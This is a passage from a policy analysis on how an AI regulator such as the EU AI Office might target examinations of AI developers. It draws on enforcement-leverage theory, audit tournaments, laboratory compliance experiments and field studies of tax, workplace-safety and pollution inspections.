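The tax model's results depend heavily on the assumption that examinations always find breaches. If an examination found a breach only half the time and the fine were 300 million, the expected fine per examination would still be 150 million, but a targeted developer could breach, pass its examination and regain trust. The highest cost at which it complies would fall from 64 million to 47 million, so the developer would stop complying altogether. Friesen notes that the approach still works as long as examinations can tell good conduct from bad to some extent, and raising the targeted rate to 0.27 would restore compliance. But the developer would then be targeted, and so comply, only about 16% of the time, because the Office would catch its breaches half as often while it was trusted.

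Leverage also does not help a regulator that wants every developer to comply all the time. A developer that would comply in both groups spends the same 50 million in each, so Friesen concludes that the threat of being moved to the targeted group does not deter it from violating. Only the expected fine in the trusted group can deter it, and to make that fine high enough, the Office would have to examine trusted developers with a probability of one third, the same as without groups.

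The burden of answering examinations adds very little to the leverage. If each one again costs 10 million euros to answer, a complying developer in the targeted group pays about 4.6 million more before it regains trust. A trusted developer that breaches has a one-in-ten chance of incurring that extra cost, which adds less than half a million to the expected cost of the breach. The burden alone would make trusted developers comply only if each examination cost more than 800 million euros to answer.

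Friesen expected regulators to want full or nearly full compliance for toxic substances and to accept less for milder hazards. Dangerous AI capabilities belong with the toxic substances. Friesen also reports a related objection that Harford and Harrington raised in 1991. When regulators sort firms into two groups, firms with identical costs clean up by different amounts, so the total cost is higher than it needs to be and society may be worse off than under uniform inspection. Harford and Harrington still thought that linking scrutiny to a firm's record was the cheapest way to reach a given level of compliance with a given standard. An average level of compliance across firms may be good enough for smoke, but it probably isn't for safeguards against misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless developer.

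The regulator also has to know how much compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results may not hold unless all firms are identical and the regulator knows their costs. Suppose that half of the developers in the example have a compliance cost of 70 million. They never comply, and once the Office has caught them they stay in the targeted group permanently, where each uses a quarter of an examination per year to no effect. A targeted rate of 0.27 would make them comply, but an Office that didn't know their costs might conclude that they would never do so.

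Another variant lets firms earn trust with something more durable than a clean examination. In *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* (2015), the regulator considers both a firm's record and whether it has adopted cleaner technology. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a permanent testing team with the tools to evaluate every new model. Such investments could stop trusted developers from breaching the rules. If they cut the yearly cost of complying to less than 15 million, the expected fine for a trusted developer would exceed that cost, and the developer would comply in both groups. Trusting a developer for adopting something that leaves its yearly costs unchanged, such as a policy document, would be much harder to justify.

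Firms in Harrington's model cannot leave the regulated system, but an AI developer can keep a model out of Europe. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) analyses firms that can comply, violate or stay out of a regulated activity when the regulator also rewards good compliance records. In that setting, the largest possible penalty may not be the best one. If the Office made targeted status too burdensome, some developers might withdraw, and Europeans would lose access to models that may have been safe.

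Friesen's improvement is to move firms into the targeted group at random. Firms still have to pass an examination to leave, so they have a reason to comply while they are there, and the regulator doesn't need to examine the trusted group. In the example, the regulator could move trusted developers to the targeted group with a probability of 7% a year and examine targeted ones with a probability of 17%. This would achieve the same 29% compliance while examining a developer in only 5% of years, compared with 14% in the original example and about 8% under the best version of Harrington's scheme. But the method doesn't work when the regulator wants high compliance or when compliance is very expensive. An AI regulator would also have to accept never examining the developers it trusted, and in Friesen's model trusted firms always breach.

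Heyes describes a further problem with inspecting some firms more often. Firms can spend money to make themselves hard to inspect, and frequent inspections make that spending more worthwhile, so emissions may even rise. More thorough inspections tend to lead firms to choose methods that are easier to check. On this argument, the AI Office should examine targeted developers in more depth, whereas the Commission's statement mentions more requests.

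Finally, an agency has limited staff, but fixed inspection probabilities make its workload depend on how many firms it trusts. With rates of 0.1 and 0.25, the 21 companies that signed the whole Code would need about two examinations a year if the Office trusted all of them and about five if it trusted none. Liu's (2008) *Essays on Environmental Policies Under Incomplete Enforcement* fixes the number of inspections instead of the probabilities. Each year the regulator ranks the inspected firms by emissions and puts the worst into the targeted group and the best into the trusted group. It moves the same number each way, so the groups never change size. A firm that meets the standard can still end up in the targeted group if the others do better.

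In Liu's model, firms in both groups make more effort than under uniform inspection, because the ranking gives even a trusted firm a reason to beat its rivals. In one simulation with ten firms and four inspections, random inspection produced the least total effort. Liu and Neilson (2013), in *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity*, concluded from simulations that about two thirds of inspections should go to targeted firms. If the AI Office could conduct six examinations a year, it might examine four targeted signatories every year and two of the other 17.

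### Ranking developers against each other

Regulators can also decide whom to audit this year by comparing firms with one another. Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee (2011), in *Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms*, developed schemes, called audit tournaments, in which the regulator compares firms' disclosures or imperfect signs of their compliance effort, and the firms that look worst are more likely to be audited. Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015) extended the idea over time in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, where firms that may differ in size compete to avoid being targeted for future audits.

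One advantage of a tournament for AI is that a regulator can often tell which of two frameworks is weaker without knowing how good either should be, even where the Code's standards are vague. A developer can't settle for a fixed minimum, since its rivals may do more. But the regulator needs reports it can compare, and the Code's Model Reports might be suitable.

Tournaments are less reliable with only a handful of developers. Suppose there are five developers like the one above and an AI Office that can examine only one a year. The Office can tell from the developers' reports who is skipping safety work, and it examines one of those developers. If all five comply, a developer that stops will certainly be examined and fined 150 million, so they all keep complying. But if all five skip the work, each has a one-in-five chance of examination and an expected fine of 30 million. That is less than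 the 50 million it would cost to comply, so no developer gains by complying alone.

Either outcome can last, and the developers prefer the second. The tipping point is three developers in breach, when each expects a fine of exactly 50 million. Hundreds of firms would find it hard to coordinate such a slide, but five companies that hire each other's staff and read each other's publications could do it without any agreement, by noticing that standards were slipping everywhere. The regulator's ranking would look much the same as before. The regulator could guard against this by adding a fixed minimum standard to the ranking, or by keeping enough staff to examine several developers when several look bad. With two examinations a year, each of the five would face an expected fine of 60 million for skipping the work, and they would all do better to comply.

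A very uneven field also weakens the competition, because developers far ahead or far behind know that a little more effort will not change whether they come last.

The same crowding appears in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (1984), where Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde assumed that the tax office could afford only a limited number of audits, so one person's cheating made the office less likely to audit others. A given audit policy could lead to several outcomes. When the tax office also chose its policy strategically and its budget was too small for the audits it wanted, generally everyone who could cheat did.

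### Whether the regulator will carry out the threat

In the models so far, the regulator always does what it said it would. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) drops that assumption. Taxpayers first report either a high or a low income, and the tax office then decides how many of the low reports to audit. This is an inspection game like the one in the tax model, in which audits that find nothing look wasteful. Taxpayers would see through any announced policy that the office would not want to carry out once the reports were in, and the model excludes such "empty threats".

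How many developers remain in breach depends on the cost and benefit of an examination. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer that skips its safety work causes an expected 100 million euros of harm a year, and that an examination has a 50% chance of finding the problem in time to prevent the harm. If an examination costs the Office 3 million euros, it is worth doing only when the chance of a breach is at least 6%. If fewer than 6% of developers were in breach, the Office would stop examining them and more would breach. If more than 6% were, it would examine everyone and they would all comply. In the only equilibrium, 6% of developers are in breach and the Office examines one in three.

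The steady 6% breach rate depends on the Office counting the full harm to the public. An official who valued preventing a year's harm at only 12 million, perhaps because the public rarely hears about accidents that were prevented, would tolerate half of all developers being in breach.

Graetz and colleagues assume that some taxpayers always report truthfully, whatever the odds of an audit, while others calculate whether to cheat. In their formula, as the share of calculating taxpayers falls, each of them cheats more often, so the total amount of cheating stays the same until all of them cheat. Applied to AI developers, this means that if half would do the safety work anyway, the other half would skip it 12% of the time. The Office can't tell the two kinds apart before an examination, so the honest developers make each examination less likely to find a violation.

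The commitment problem is worse for Harrington's scheme. In the worked example, half the examinations go to targeted developers, which all comply, and half to trusted ones, which all breach. An official judged on how many breaches the Office finds would soon stop examining the targeted group, and the developers there would then stop complying. The scheme works only if the Office keeps spending half its effort on examinations it expects will find no breaches.

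A regulator can partly commit itself to a rate of examination. It could publish the rate for each group, so that developers would notice if it fell short, or a law could set a minimum number of examinations a year. Under such a quota, the Office would still choose whom to examine but could not skip examinations altogether. Neither measure ensures that the examinations are thorough, since an official who expects to find nothing can meet a quota with quick ones.

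### Paying outside auditors to look

Governments could also rely on private auditors, who need an incentive to audit well. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models auditors who choose whether to invest in good methods for testing advanced AI. In the model, good auditors catch an unsafe company 60% of the time and poor ones never do, but good methods cost more than they earn. AI companies race to bring new capabilities to market, and those that skip safety work move faster. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to skip safety work.

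In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they caught did not keep companies safe in the long run. Companies behaved safely when they faced a good auditor, so good auditors caught nobody and earned nothing for their investment. Auditors eventually stopped investing, and companies went back to being unsafe. This is the commitment problem again, since auditors paid per catch have no incentive to keep investing once deterrence works.

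Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. In simulations, good auditors earned their fee even when they found nothing, and unsafe conduct became much less common, though it did not disappear. The fee has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing methods, and the main simulations set that cost at one unit and the fee at 1.2. That fee was too small to make good auditing profitable when companies stayed unsafe whatever their auditors did, so the method works better at keeping a market safe than at making an unsafe one safe. Combining it with bounties made it less effective.

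The Commission would face the same choice in writing contracts for the independent experts it can appoint to evaluate models. Two of the model's assumptions fit that market badly. The main results assume 50 AI companies, and the benefit was weaker with about ten, which is closer to the number of developers at the frontier. The model also assumes that the government can find out which unsafe companies the auditors missed by monitoring incidents. Monitoring would soon reveal a flaw that causes frequent small failures, but an auditor could collect its fee for years without checking a safeguard that matters only in a catastrophe, and taking the money back afterwards would be little use.

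## Laboratory experiments on conditional inspection

The models of leverage and tournaments show what a firm would do if it calculated correctly. Economists have tested them by paying people, mostly students, to play the role of the firm. In a typical experiment, a participant decides in each round whether to pay to comply or keep the money, and a computer then inspects some participants under a rule the researchers chose. The researchers know what everyone did, including the people the computer never inspected.

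Field data rarely show that much. Alm (1996), in *Explaining Tax Compliance*, points out that people try to hide what researchers want to measure, and that even the American tax office's line-by-line audits of about 50,000 returns missed some income. Bayer (2022), in *The double dividend of relative auditing*, adds that no two industries are identical and that a government could hardly assign audit rules to them at random. Random assignment would be even harder for an AI regulator, with only 21 full signatories to divide into groups.

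### Inspection that depends on a person's record

Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared random tax audits with rules that based the chance of an audit on what a person reported. The conditional rules produced far more compliance than random audits, even when the random audits covered half of all returns. A cutoff rule, which audits people who report less than a set amount, was the most effective but required many audits. An AI regulator supervises so few firms that it could perhaps do something similar, such as examining every developer whose Model Report omits a required test.

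Two other rules added audits for anyone caught under-reporting, one of earlier returns and the other of later returns. Both rules increased compliance, but auditing earlier returns increased it more. Cason and Gangadharan explain that someone who faces extra audits only in the future can cheat until caught and then report honestly for the two rounds that the extra audits last, whereas nobody can change an old return. They doubted that environmental regulators could audit past behavior this way, because no one can measure last year's emissions now. An AI regulator could do so in part. If a developer keeps its old models, the AI Office can test one released two years ago, though it would struggle to establish how well the developer had protected that model at the time.

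Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, compared simple random inspection with Harrington's two-group scheme and Friesen's version of it, which picks its targets at random. Friesen's scheme needed the fewest inspections, but random inspection produced the most compliance, with Harrington's scheme in between. Harrington's scheme did well on compliance per inspection. A short-staffed regulator dealing with late paperwork might accept more violations in return for fewer inspections. For safeguards against misuse, where one careless developer can cause serious harm, random inspection at the higher rate looks like the better choice.

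Clark and colleagues used a single compliance cost, while Cason and Gangadharan used several, with 114 students at Purdue University who each made 61 choices. The computer inspected participants in the trusted group 20% of the time, with a fine of 50 experimental dollars for a violation, and those in the targeted group 50% of the time, with a fine of 300. Participants caught violating in the trusted group were moved to the targeted group. Those who passed an inspection there had either a 10% or a 90% chance of returning to the trusted group.

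The theory predicted that everyone in the trusted group would violate unless complying cost almost nothing. Participants in that group violated between 73% and 93% of the time. This is the firmest result in these experiments, and it counts against any policy that rarely inspects trusted firms and expects them to comply. Clark and colleagues found much the same when they used the labels "Option A" and "Option B" instead of loaded words such as "violate", with only 12% of trusted participants complying.

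The table shows how often participants in the targeted group violated the rules.

| Chance that a clean inspection restores trust | Cost of complying | Predicted violations | Observed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 200 | 100% | 49% |
| 10% | 375 | 100% | 81% |
| 90% | 100 | 0% | 18% |
| 90% | 200 | 0% | 37% |
| 90% | 375 | 100% | 64% |

The expected fine in this group was 150, so when complying cost 200, the only reason to comply was the hope of regaining trust. In theory, raising the chance of regaining it from 10% to 90% should have cut violations from 100% to zero, but they fell only from 49% to 37%. Leverage therefore works, but much less sharply than in theory. When complying cost 375, nobody should have complied in theory, yet the better chance of regaining trust still cut violations by 17 points.

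At a cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, the errors in the two groups cancelled out. Participants broke the rules in 70% of their choices, and the model's long-run prediction was 69%. In the other cases, the overall rate missed the prediction by 10 to 42 percentage points. At the same cost with only a 10% chance of return, for example, the model predicted that participants would always break the rules, but they did so in 58% of their choices. A regulator therefore could not rely on the theory even to predict average violation rates.

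Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, and make fewer when a mistake costs more. A model with a single parameter for the size of these errors predicted every violation rate to within 14 percentage points. They also tested risk aversion as an explanation and found no sign of it. Harrington's scheme is least expensive when it uses just enough inspection to make a targeted firm prefer compliance, but a firm that makes errors of this kind would then comply only about half the time.

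The AI developer in the earlier example is in nearly that position. While targeted, it expects total costs of 310 million euros if it complies this year and 317 million if it does not, so a small miscalculation could reverse the comparison. Suppose the AI Office instead examined targeted developers every other year and restored trust after only half of the clean examinations. The developer would still spend 29% of its time in the targeted group, but breaching while targeted would now cost it 44 million euros more than complying. This wider margin for error would require 50% more examinations, with the Office examining the developer in 21% of years instead of 14%.

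### Comparing participants with each other

Gilpatric and colleagues also took their audit tournaments to the laboratory. They tested two versions against random audits, and participants reported more under both.

In *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) put 120 students in groups of five. Each student chose how much to produce, which earned money but imposed a cost on the whole group, and then how much of that output to report, paying 70 cents for each unit reported. In each of 25 rounds, a computer inspected two of the five. It picked them at random under one rule, while under the other, a tournament, it roughly estimated everyone's output and inspected the two with the largest gap between estimate and report.

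The theory predicted that students would hide 21 units on average under random inspection and about 9 under the tournament. They actually hid 15 and 4. The tournament reduced hiding by just over two thirds with the same number of inspections. It also reduced output slightly, which the theory had not predicted. Students overproduced less, and the group obtained 77% of the maximum joint benefit, compared with 61% under random inspection.

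The share of students who hid something hardly changed, however. It was between 70% and 90% in both treatments, and nobody reported honestly in all 25 rounds. The tournament made people cheat by smaller amounts. That would help more with work that a developer can do more or less of, such as running evaluations, than with a safeguard that is either in place or missing.

The average student inspected under the tournament was also hiding less, 5.7 units compared with 15 under random inspection, because the threat of being ranked last had already made everyone report more. An official judged by the size of the violations uncovered would conclude that the tournament had failed and might return to random inspection.

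The earlier example of five developers showed that a tournament can fail if everyone relaxes together. In a 2004 audit experiment, Alm and McKee treat tax compliance as a coordination game with a similar weakness. If the tax office audits people who stand out from their group, no one is singled out when all report equally little. Cason and colleagues did not see people relax together in this way, although the same five students stayed together and saw each other's reports. Hiding stayed roughly constant under the tournament and grew under random inspection. But their computer inspected two people in five, and in the earlier example the developers could all relax together only when the regulator examined one.

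The auditor's information also matters a good deal when choosing whom to inspect depends on comparing people. Gilpatric and colleagues gave all their participants the same income, and Alm and McKee's 2004 design assumed that the tax office could sort people into groups with identical incomes. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (Fišar, Krčál and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption. Its 200 participants, mostly students in the Czech city of Brno, each received a random income between 0 and 200 crowns, declared some of it and paid 60% tax on what they declared.

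All three of their audit rules had an average audit rate of 40%. One was random. Another made an audit more likely for people who declared less income than others in their group of five, and the third made it more likely for people who had hidden more than the others, as if the tax office had a rough independent estimate of each person's income. The table gives averages in crowns.

| | Random audits | Comparing declarations | Comparing hidden income |
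|---|---|---|---|
| Declared income, predicted | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Declared income, observed | 53 | 63 | 71 |
| Revenue from taxes and fines, predicted | 40 | 47 | 53 |
| Revenue from taxes and fines, observed | 51 | 53 | 55 |

Both comparative rules made people declare more, but comparing declarations alone raised hardly more revenue than random audits, and the difference was not statistically significant. The theory had predicted a gain of 17%. One reason for the shortfall is that participants facing random audits declared over half their income, although declaring none would have been most profitable, which left less room for improvement. The other is that the comparison singled out the wrong people. Participants with low incomes looked suspicious because they had little to declare, while richer participants could hide large sums and still declare more than the rest of their group.

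The same could happen to an AI regulator that ranked developers by how many risks they disclosed. A leading developer that knew of 100 weaknesses in its model and reported 50 would look more open than a small one that reported all 30 of its own. Independent evidence helps, and in this experiment it raised declarations further and made audits of richer participants slightly more likely. The AI Office could do the equivalent by running some of its own tests on every model before judging which reports seem incomplete.

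Bayer studied conditional inspection rules for companies that compete in a market. In one version, the chance of detection rose smoothly the further a company's declared profit fell below its competitor's. In another, it depended only on which company declared less, regardless of the size of the gap. In theory, such rules reduce evasion and lead companies to produce more, which benefits their customers. Both effects appeared in the laboratory. But further experiments showed that output rose for a different reason than the one in the theory, so it is risky to assume that the same effect would appear among AI companies.

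### Promised leniency and weak inspections

The European Commission has told developers in advance which of them can expect less scrutiny. Alm and McKee tested a similar announcement in *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, telling some people that they would be audited and others that they would not. The first group complied more, the second complied less, and overall compliance fell. The experiment is an extreme case, because signatories to the Code still face some chance of examination. Even so, it suggests that the Commission should announce how many signatories it will examine each year but not which ones.

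The quality of an inspection also affects later compliance. Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, varied how much of a participant's undeclared income an audit uncovered. Compliance in later rounds rose after effective audits and fell after ineffective ones, and relatively compliant participants reacted most strongly. If developers react the same way, a superficial examination could be worse than none, since it would show a fairly careful company how little the examiners notice. The AI Office's first examinations are the most likely to be superficial, because its methods will be new.

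In laboratory experiments, even a sound inspection can reduce compliance afterwards. Participants in the Brno experiment declared almost 5 crowns less in the round after an audit, perhaps because they thought another was unlikely so soon. Cason and colleagues found that students under random inspection were more likely to hide everything after being inspected. Field studies usually find the opposite. Fišar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because real audits correct honest mistakes as well as catching deliberate evasion, and people in a simple laboratory game make few honest mistakes. Developers interpreting a vague code will make many, so the field result is probably the better guide for them.

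### How far students resemble AI developers

The main strength of these experiments is that only the selection rule changes. When one group of students hides two thirds less than another under the same fines and number of inspections, the rule must be the cause. Comparing signatories with other developers could not support such a claim, because the two groups differ in much besides the scrutiny they receive.

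Their basic finding seems to hold beyond American students. Alm, Cox and Sadiraj (2019), in *Audit State Dependent Taxpayer Compliance*, ran the first tax compliance experiment in Colombia and again found that compliance rose with enforcement, especially with the audit rate.

The stakes were small, though. Cason and Gangadharan paid one real dollar for every 1,500 experimental ones, so a participant who chose to comply at a cost of 200 gave up 13 cents, and few people calculate carefully for that amount. Participants' errors shrank as they gained experience, and a company with 50 million euros at stake can hire people to do the calculation. A developer might therefore respond more sharply than the students did and behave more as the theory predicts, including skipping the work once it is trusted.

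On the other hand, the instructions told the students the inspection rates, the fine and the cost of complying. A developer has to guess all of these except perhaps the cost of complying, so its lawyers may calculate correctly from wrong estimates.

A student in these experiments also decides alone whether to comply and pays the fine if caught. In a company, an engineer may shorten a test to meet a deadline, a manager may never hear about it, and the shareholders pay the fine. Cason and Gangadharan left open whether groups make the same errors as individuals. The effect on a company would depend largely on whether the threat of closer scrutiny influences the people who do the testing, which a laboratory game with one decision-maker cannot show.

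Inspections in the two-group experiment also made no errors, and everyone agreed on what counted as a violation because participants had either paid the compliance cost or not. A developer accused of an inadequate safety framework can dispute the standard, and may win, or it can propose a remedy or negotiate a settlement. This weakens every scheme that depends on past findings, because the regulator must establish a breach before it can move the developer to a targeted group. Comparing developers with each other requires no such finding, but the Brno results suggest that it requires good independent information.

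A computer also played the inspector and applied its rule in every round, no matter how many clean inspections came before. These experiments therefore do not test whether a regulator would keep inspecting targeted firms that it expects to find compliant.

Cason and Gangadharan randomly assigned participants to start in the trusted or the targeted group. Developers choose their own starting group when they decide whether to sign the Code, so the experiment cannot show which kinds of developer would sign.

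## Field evidence on targeted inspection of taxpayers and firms

Researchers outside the laboratory can rarely choose whom an inspector visits. But some tax offices and safety agencies pick part of their caseload by lottery, and others allocate staff in ways that have little to do with how firms behave. Researchers can then compare taxpayers or companies that face more scrutiny with those that face less, in settings where the inspectors and the money at stake are real.

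A difference between two such groups can come from three effects. The examination effect is the change in a firm's behavior after it has been examined. The threat effect is the change in firms' behavior because they expect an examination, whether or not one happens. The rule effect is the improvement in a firm's behavior because good conduct would lead to fewer examinations. If the Commission's statement to AI developers is meant as an incentive, it depends on the rule effect, as Harrington's leverage does.

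Most field studies measure the examination effect, which can be large even when there is no rule effect. For instance, an inspector may point out a hazard that a factory had overlooked, and the factory may fix it even if the repair won't change its chance of another visit.

### Tax audits in person and by post

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, separated the effect of being audited from the effect of being threatened with an audit in an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax office thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and audited none of the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

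Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report, such as earnings from self-employment. Neither changed how much people declared of the income that employers and banks report directly to the tax office, because people were hiding almost none of it. That income made up about 95% of total income, so Danes evaded little tax overall.

A developer's safety work is more like self-reported income, because nobody outside the company routinely sends the AI Office a matching account of which tests the developer ran. Examinations and credible warnings could therefore raise compliance. The Danish result also suggests that reports from outsiders could substitute for examinations. A laboratory that tests a model under contract could send its results to the Office as well as to the developer, much as an employer reports wages.

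The Danish letters went to particular people about their own tax returns. The Commission has told developers outside the Code only that they "may" receive more requests, so its warning is probably weaker. The experiment also does not measure the rule effect, because audits and letters were assigned at random and nobody could avoid one by having been honest.

The AI Office will do much of its examining in writing, and the best evidence on how written examination compares with examination in person comes from American tax data. In the 1990s the Internal Revenue Service did more than 80% of its audits of individuals face to face. By 2023 it did about 85% by mail, partly because a mail audit costs $564 on average and a face-to-face audit costs $6,418.

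*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) studied about 380,000 self-employed Americans. The tax office audited the 2014 returns of more than 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by post. It had picked people whose returns looked risky, so to make the comparison fairer, the researchers reweighted the unaudited group to resemble the audited one on more than 200 variables, including the tax office's own risk scores. They then compared how each group's reported tax changed over time.

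| Type of audit | Began before the taxpayer filed the next return | Began after the taxpayer filed the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Up 42% (about $2,500), averaged over two years | Up 21% (about $1,600) |
| By post | Down 3% ($71) in the first year and 6% ($127) in the second | Up 26% ($1,294) in the first year |

The results were much the same for returns from 2010 to 2013. Late postal audits were the best value, raising the tax people reported the following year by more than twice what the audit cost. But about half of postal audits begin early, and those slightly reduced what people reported afterwards.

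Nobody knows why timing matters so much. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had been audited face to face said they had been audited, while most of those audited by post said they had not. Two in five recipients never answer the audit letters, and postal audits are narrower than face-to-face ones. Late postal audits worked well despite these features, so the features alone do not explain the weak results of early ones. The researchers also ruled out differences in the tax issues that early and late audits covered, and they suspect a psychological cause. The decline came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and from those earning over $70,000.

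Some of this does not carry over to requests for information under the AI Act. A developer can't mistake a formal demand from the Commission for routine mail, and risks a fine if it doesn't answer. But a narrow request could still backfire, as ineffective audits did in Kasper and Alm's laboratory experiment. A developer that receives five questions about its documentation and hears nothing more may conclude that the Office will not check its test results.

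The Commission's statement puts the number of requests first, but written questions are the kind of scrutiny that had the less reliable effect in the tax data. The Office could follow up a random selection of written answers with its own tests of the model, so that no developer could assume a request was the whole examination.

### Workplaces chosen by lottery

Firms are larger and more complex than individual taxpayers, and some of the best evidence on them comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found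 no harm to jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later and much larger study, examined a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. For many of these workplaces, OSHA used a lottery to decide which to inspect in a given year. The study found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

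That estimate is at the optimistic end. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the foundation that supported the research, reports the researchers' pre-specified analysis of 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The foundation called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

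Comparing workplaces by lottery result understates the effect of inspections because OSHA did not follow the lottery perfectly. It never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces selected, and within three years it inspected about a quarter of those not selected. Correcting for the missed inspections alone raises the estimate to a 4% reduction in injuries, or 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection. The extra inspections in the comparison group probably explain part of the remaining gap with the 9% figure, which also covers an additional year. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent between $1,400 and $4,300 to prevent each injury, which is cheap on either estimate.

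These studies measure only the examination effect. Workplaces not selected in the lottery knew that inspectors might visit them next time, so both groups faced the threat of inspection and the comparison does not capture its effect. A workplace in the lottery also could not reduce its chance of inspection that year by behaving well.

Johnson and colleagues also asked what would happen if OSHA chose its targets better. They used machine learning to predict how many injuries would occur at each workplace and how many an inspection would prevent. Inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. These estimates do not count any change in how firms behave to avoid inspection.

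The second result is convenient for an AI regulator, because it is easier to judge which models could do the most damage than which developers would improve most after an examination. A regulator that followed this rule would examine the developers with the most capable and widely used models most closely, whether or not they had signed the Code. If a signatory had the most dangerous model on the market, it would receive more scrutiny under this rule but less under the Commission's statement.

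The AI Office could not copy the method itself, which needs records of thousands of inspections, but it may not need to. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* points out that safety agencies can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they oversee, so it matters a lot which ones they choose. The AI Office, by contrast, could examine all 21 full signatories and the few other large developers within several years, so the depth of each examination probably matters more than the order.

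### When extra inspections find little

More inspections do not always help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random but still chose its ordinary inspections itself. The trial covered 960 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

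In a 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator caught no more of the extreme polluters, and compliance improved only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues traced the disappointing result to how the regulator normally behaves. Using records of 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator, they estimated that it largely reserves costly penalties for the worst polluters. Random visits usually find ordinary offenders, who are unlikely to face such penalties. The average inspection in the treated group therefore cost a plant about half as much as the average one in the comparison group.

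When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to pollute most. These might get ten discretionary inspections a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Its inspectors did well because they could recognise the worst polluters, even if they knew much less about the other plants.

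The Gujarat result weakens the case for binding a regulator to a minimum number of examinations, as the commitment problem suggests doing. If the Commission reserves fines for flagrant breaches and settles everything else informally, a quota of random examinations would mostly uncover breaches that cost the developer little. A quota would do more good if ordinary findings had consequences. However, the Indian inspectors drew on years of familiarity with the plants when choosing which to inspect, and the AI Office has only just begun its examinations. Until its staff can recognise a bad developer, random selection would lose less than it did in Gujarat, and it would help them learn.

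The experiment tests the examination effect of additional random visits. It can't isolate a rule effect, because the researchers left the regulator's discretion in place for every plant. A factory that expected ten visits a year if it looked dirty had a reason to clean up, and some of the advantage of discretion may come from that, though the factory could also have tried only to look clean.

### Escalation for repeat violators

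The American system for enforcing air pollution law is the closest real-world example of Harrington's two groups. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states inspect every plant from time to time. A plant with a violation on its record gets more inspections and higher fines. One with serious or repeated violations becomes a "high priority violator" and faces still more inspections and even higher fines. A plant has to resolve all its outstanding violations, including minor ones, to leave that status.

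Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, study what this escalation achieves, using data on 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. The table, from their working paper, shows quarterly averages. They did not count investment by plants in good standing because it seemed to be aimed at production rather than pollution.

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection | Average fine | Chance of investing in pollution control |
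|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

For example, in 2011, after a series of minor violations at a Texas refinery, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak released benzene. The plant became a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, similar to those before the leak, regulators fined it double the usual amount. The plant made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, and returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

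A table like this can't show that escalation causes plants to clean up, since the worst plants would attract more inspections under any sensible system. The researchers therefore built a model of a plant that weighs the cost of investing against the future cost of staying in trouble with the regulator. They estimated those costs from plants' behavior in different regions and industries, then simulated other policies. If the regulator fined all violators alike and collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep pollution at its current level without escalation, the regulator would have to collect 519% more in fines.

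These are large effects, and they depend on plants having different costs. In the working paper, Blundell and colleagues estimated that ending escalation would raise damage by about a fifth if every plant had the same costs, and by 167% if costs varied. Escalation helps when costs vary because the regulator can be lenient with plants that fix their problems quickly and reserve its heaviest fines for those that don't, without knowing in advance which is which. AI developers also differ a great deal in size and in how much delay costs them, but the gap between the two estimates is a reason not to apply either one to them.

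Making the steps steeper would add little. In the same simulations, doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced damage by less than 3%.

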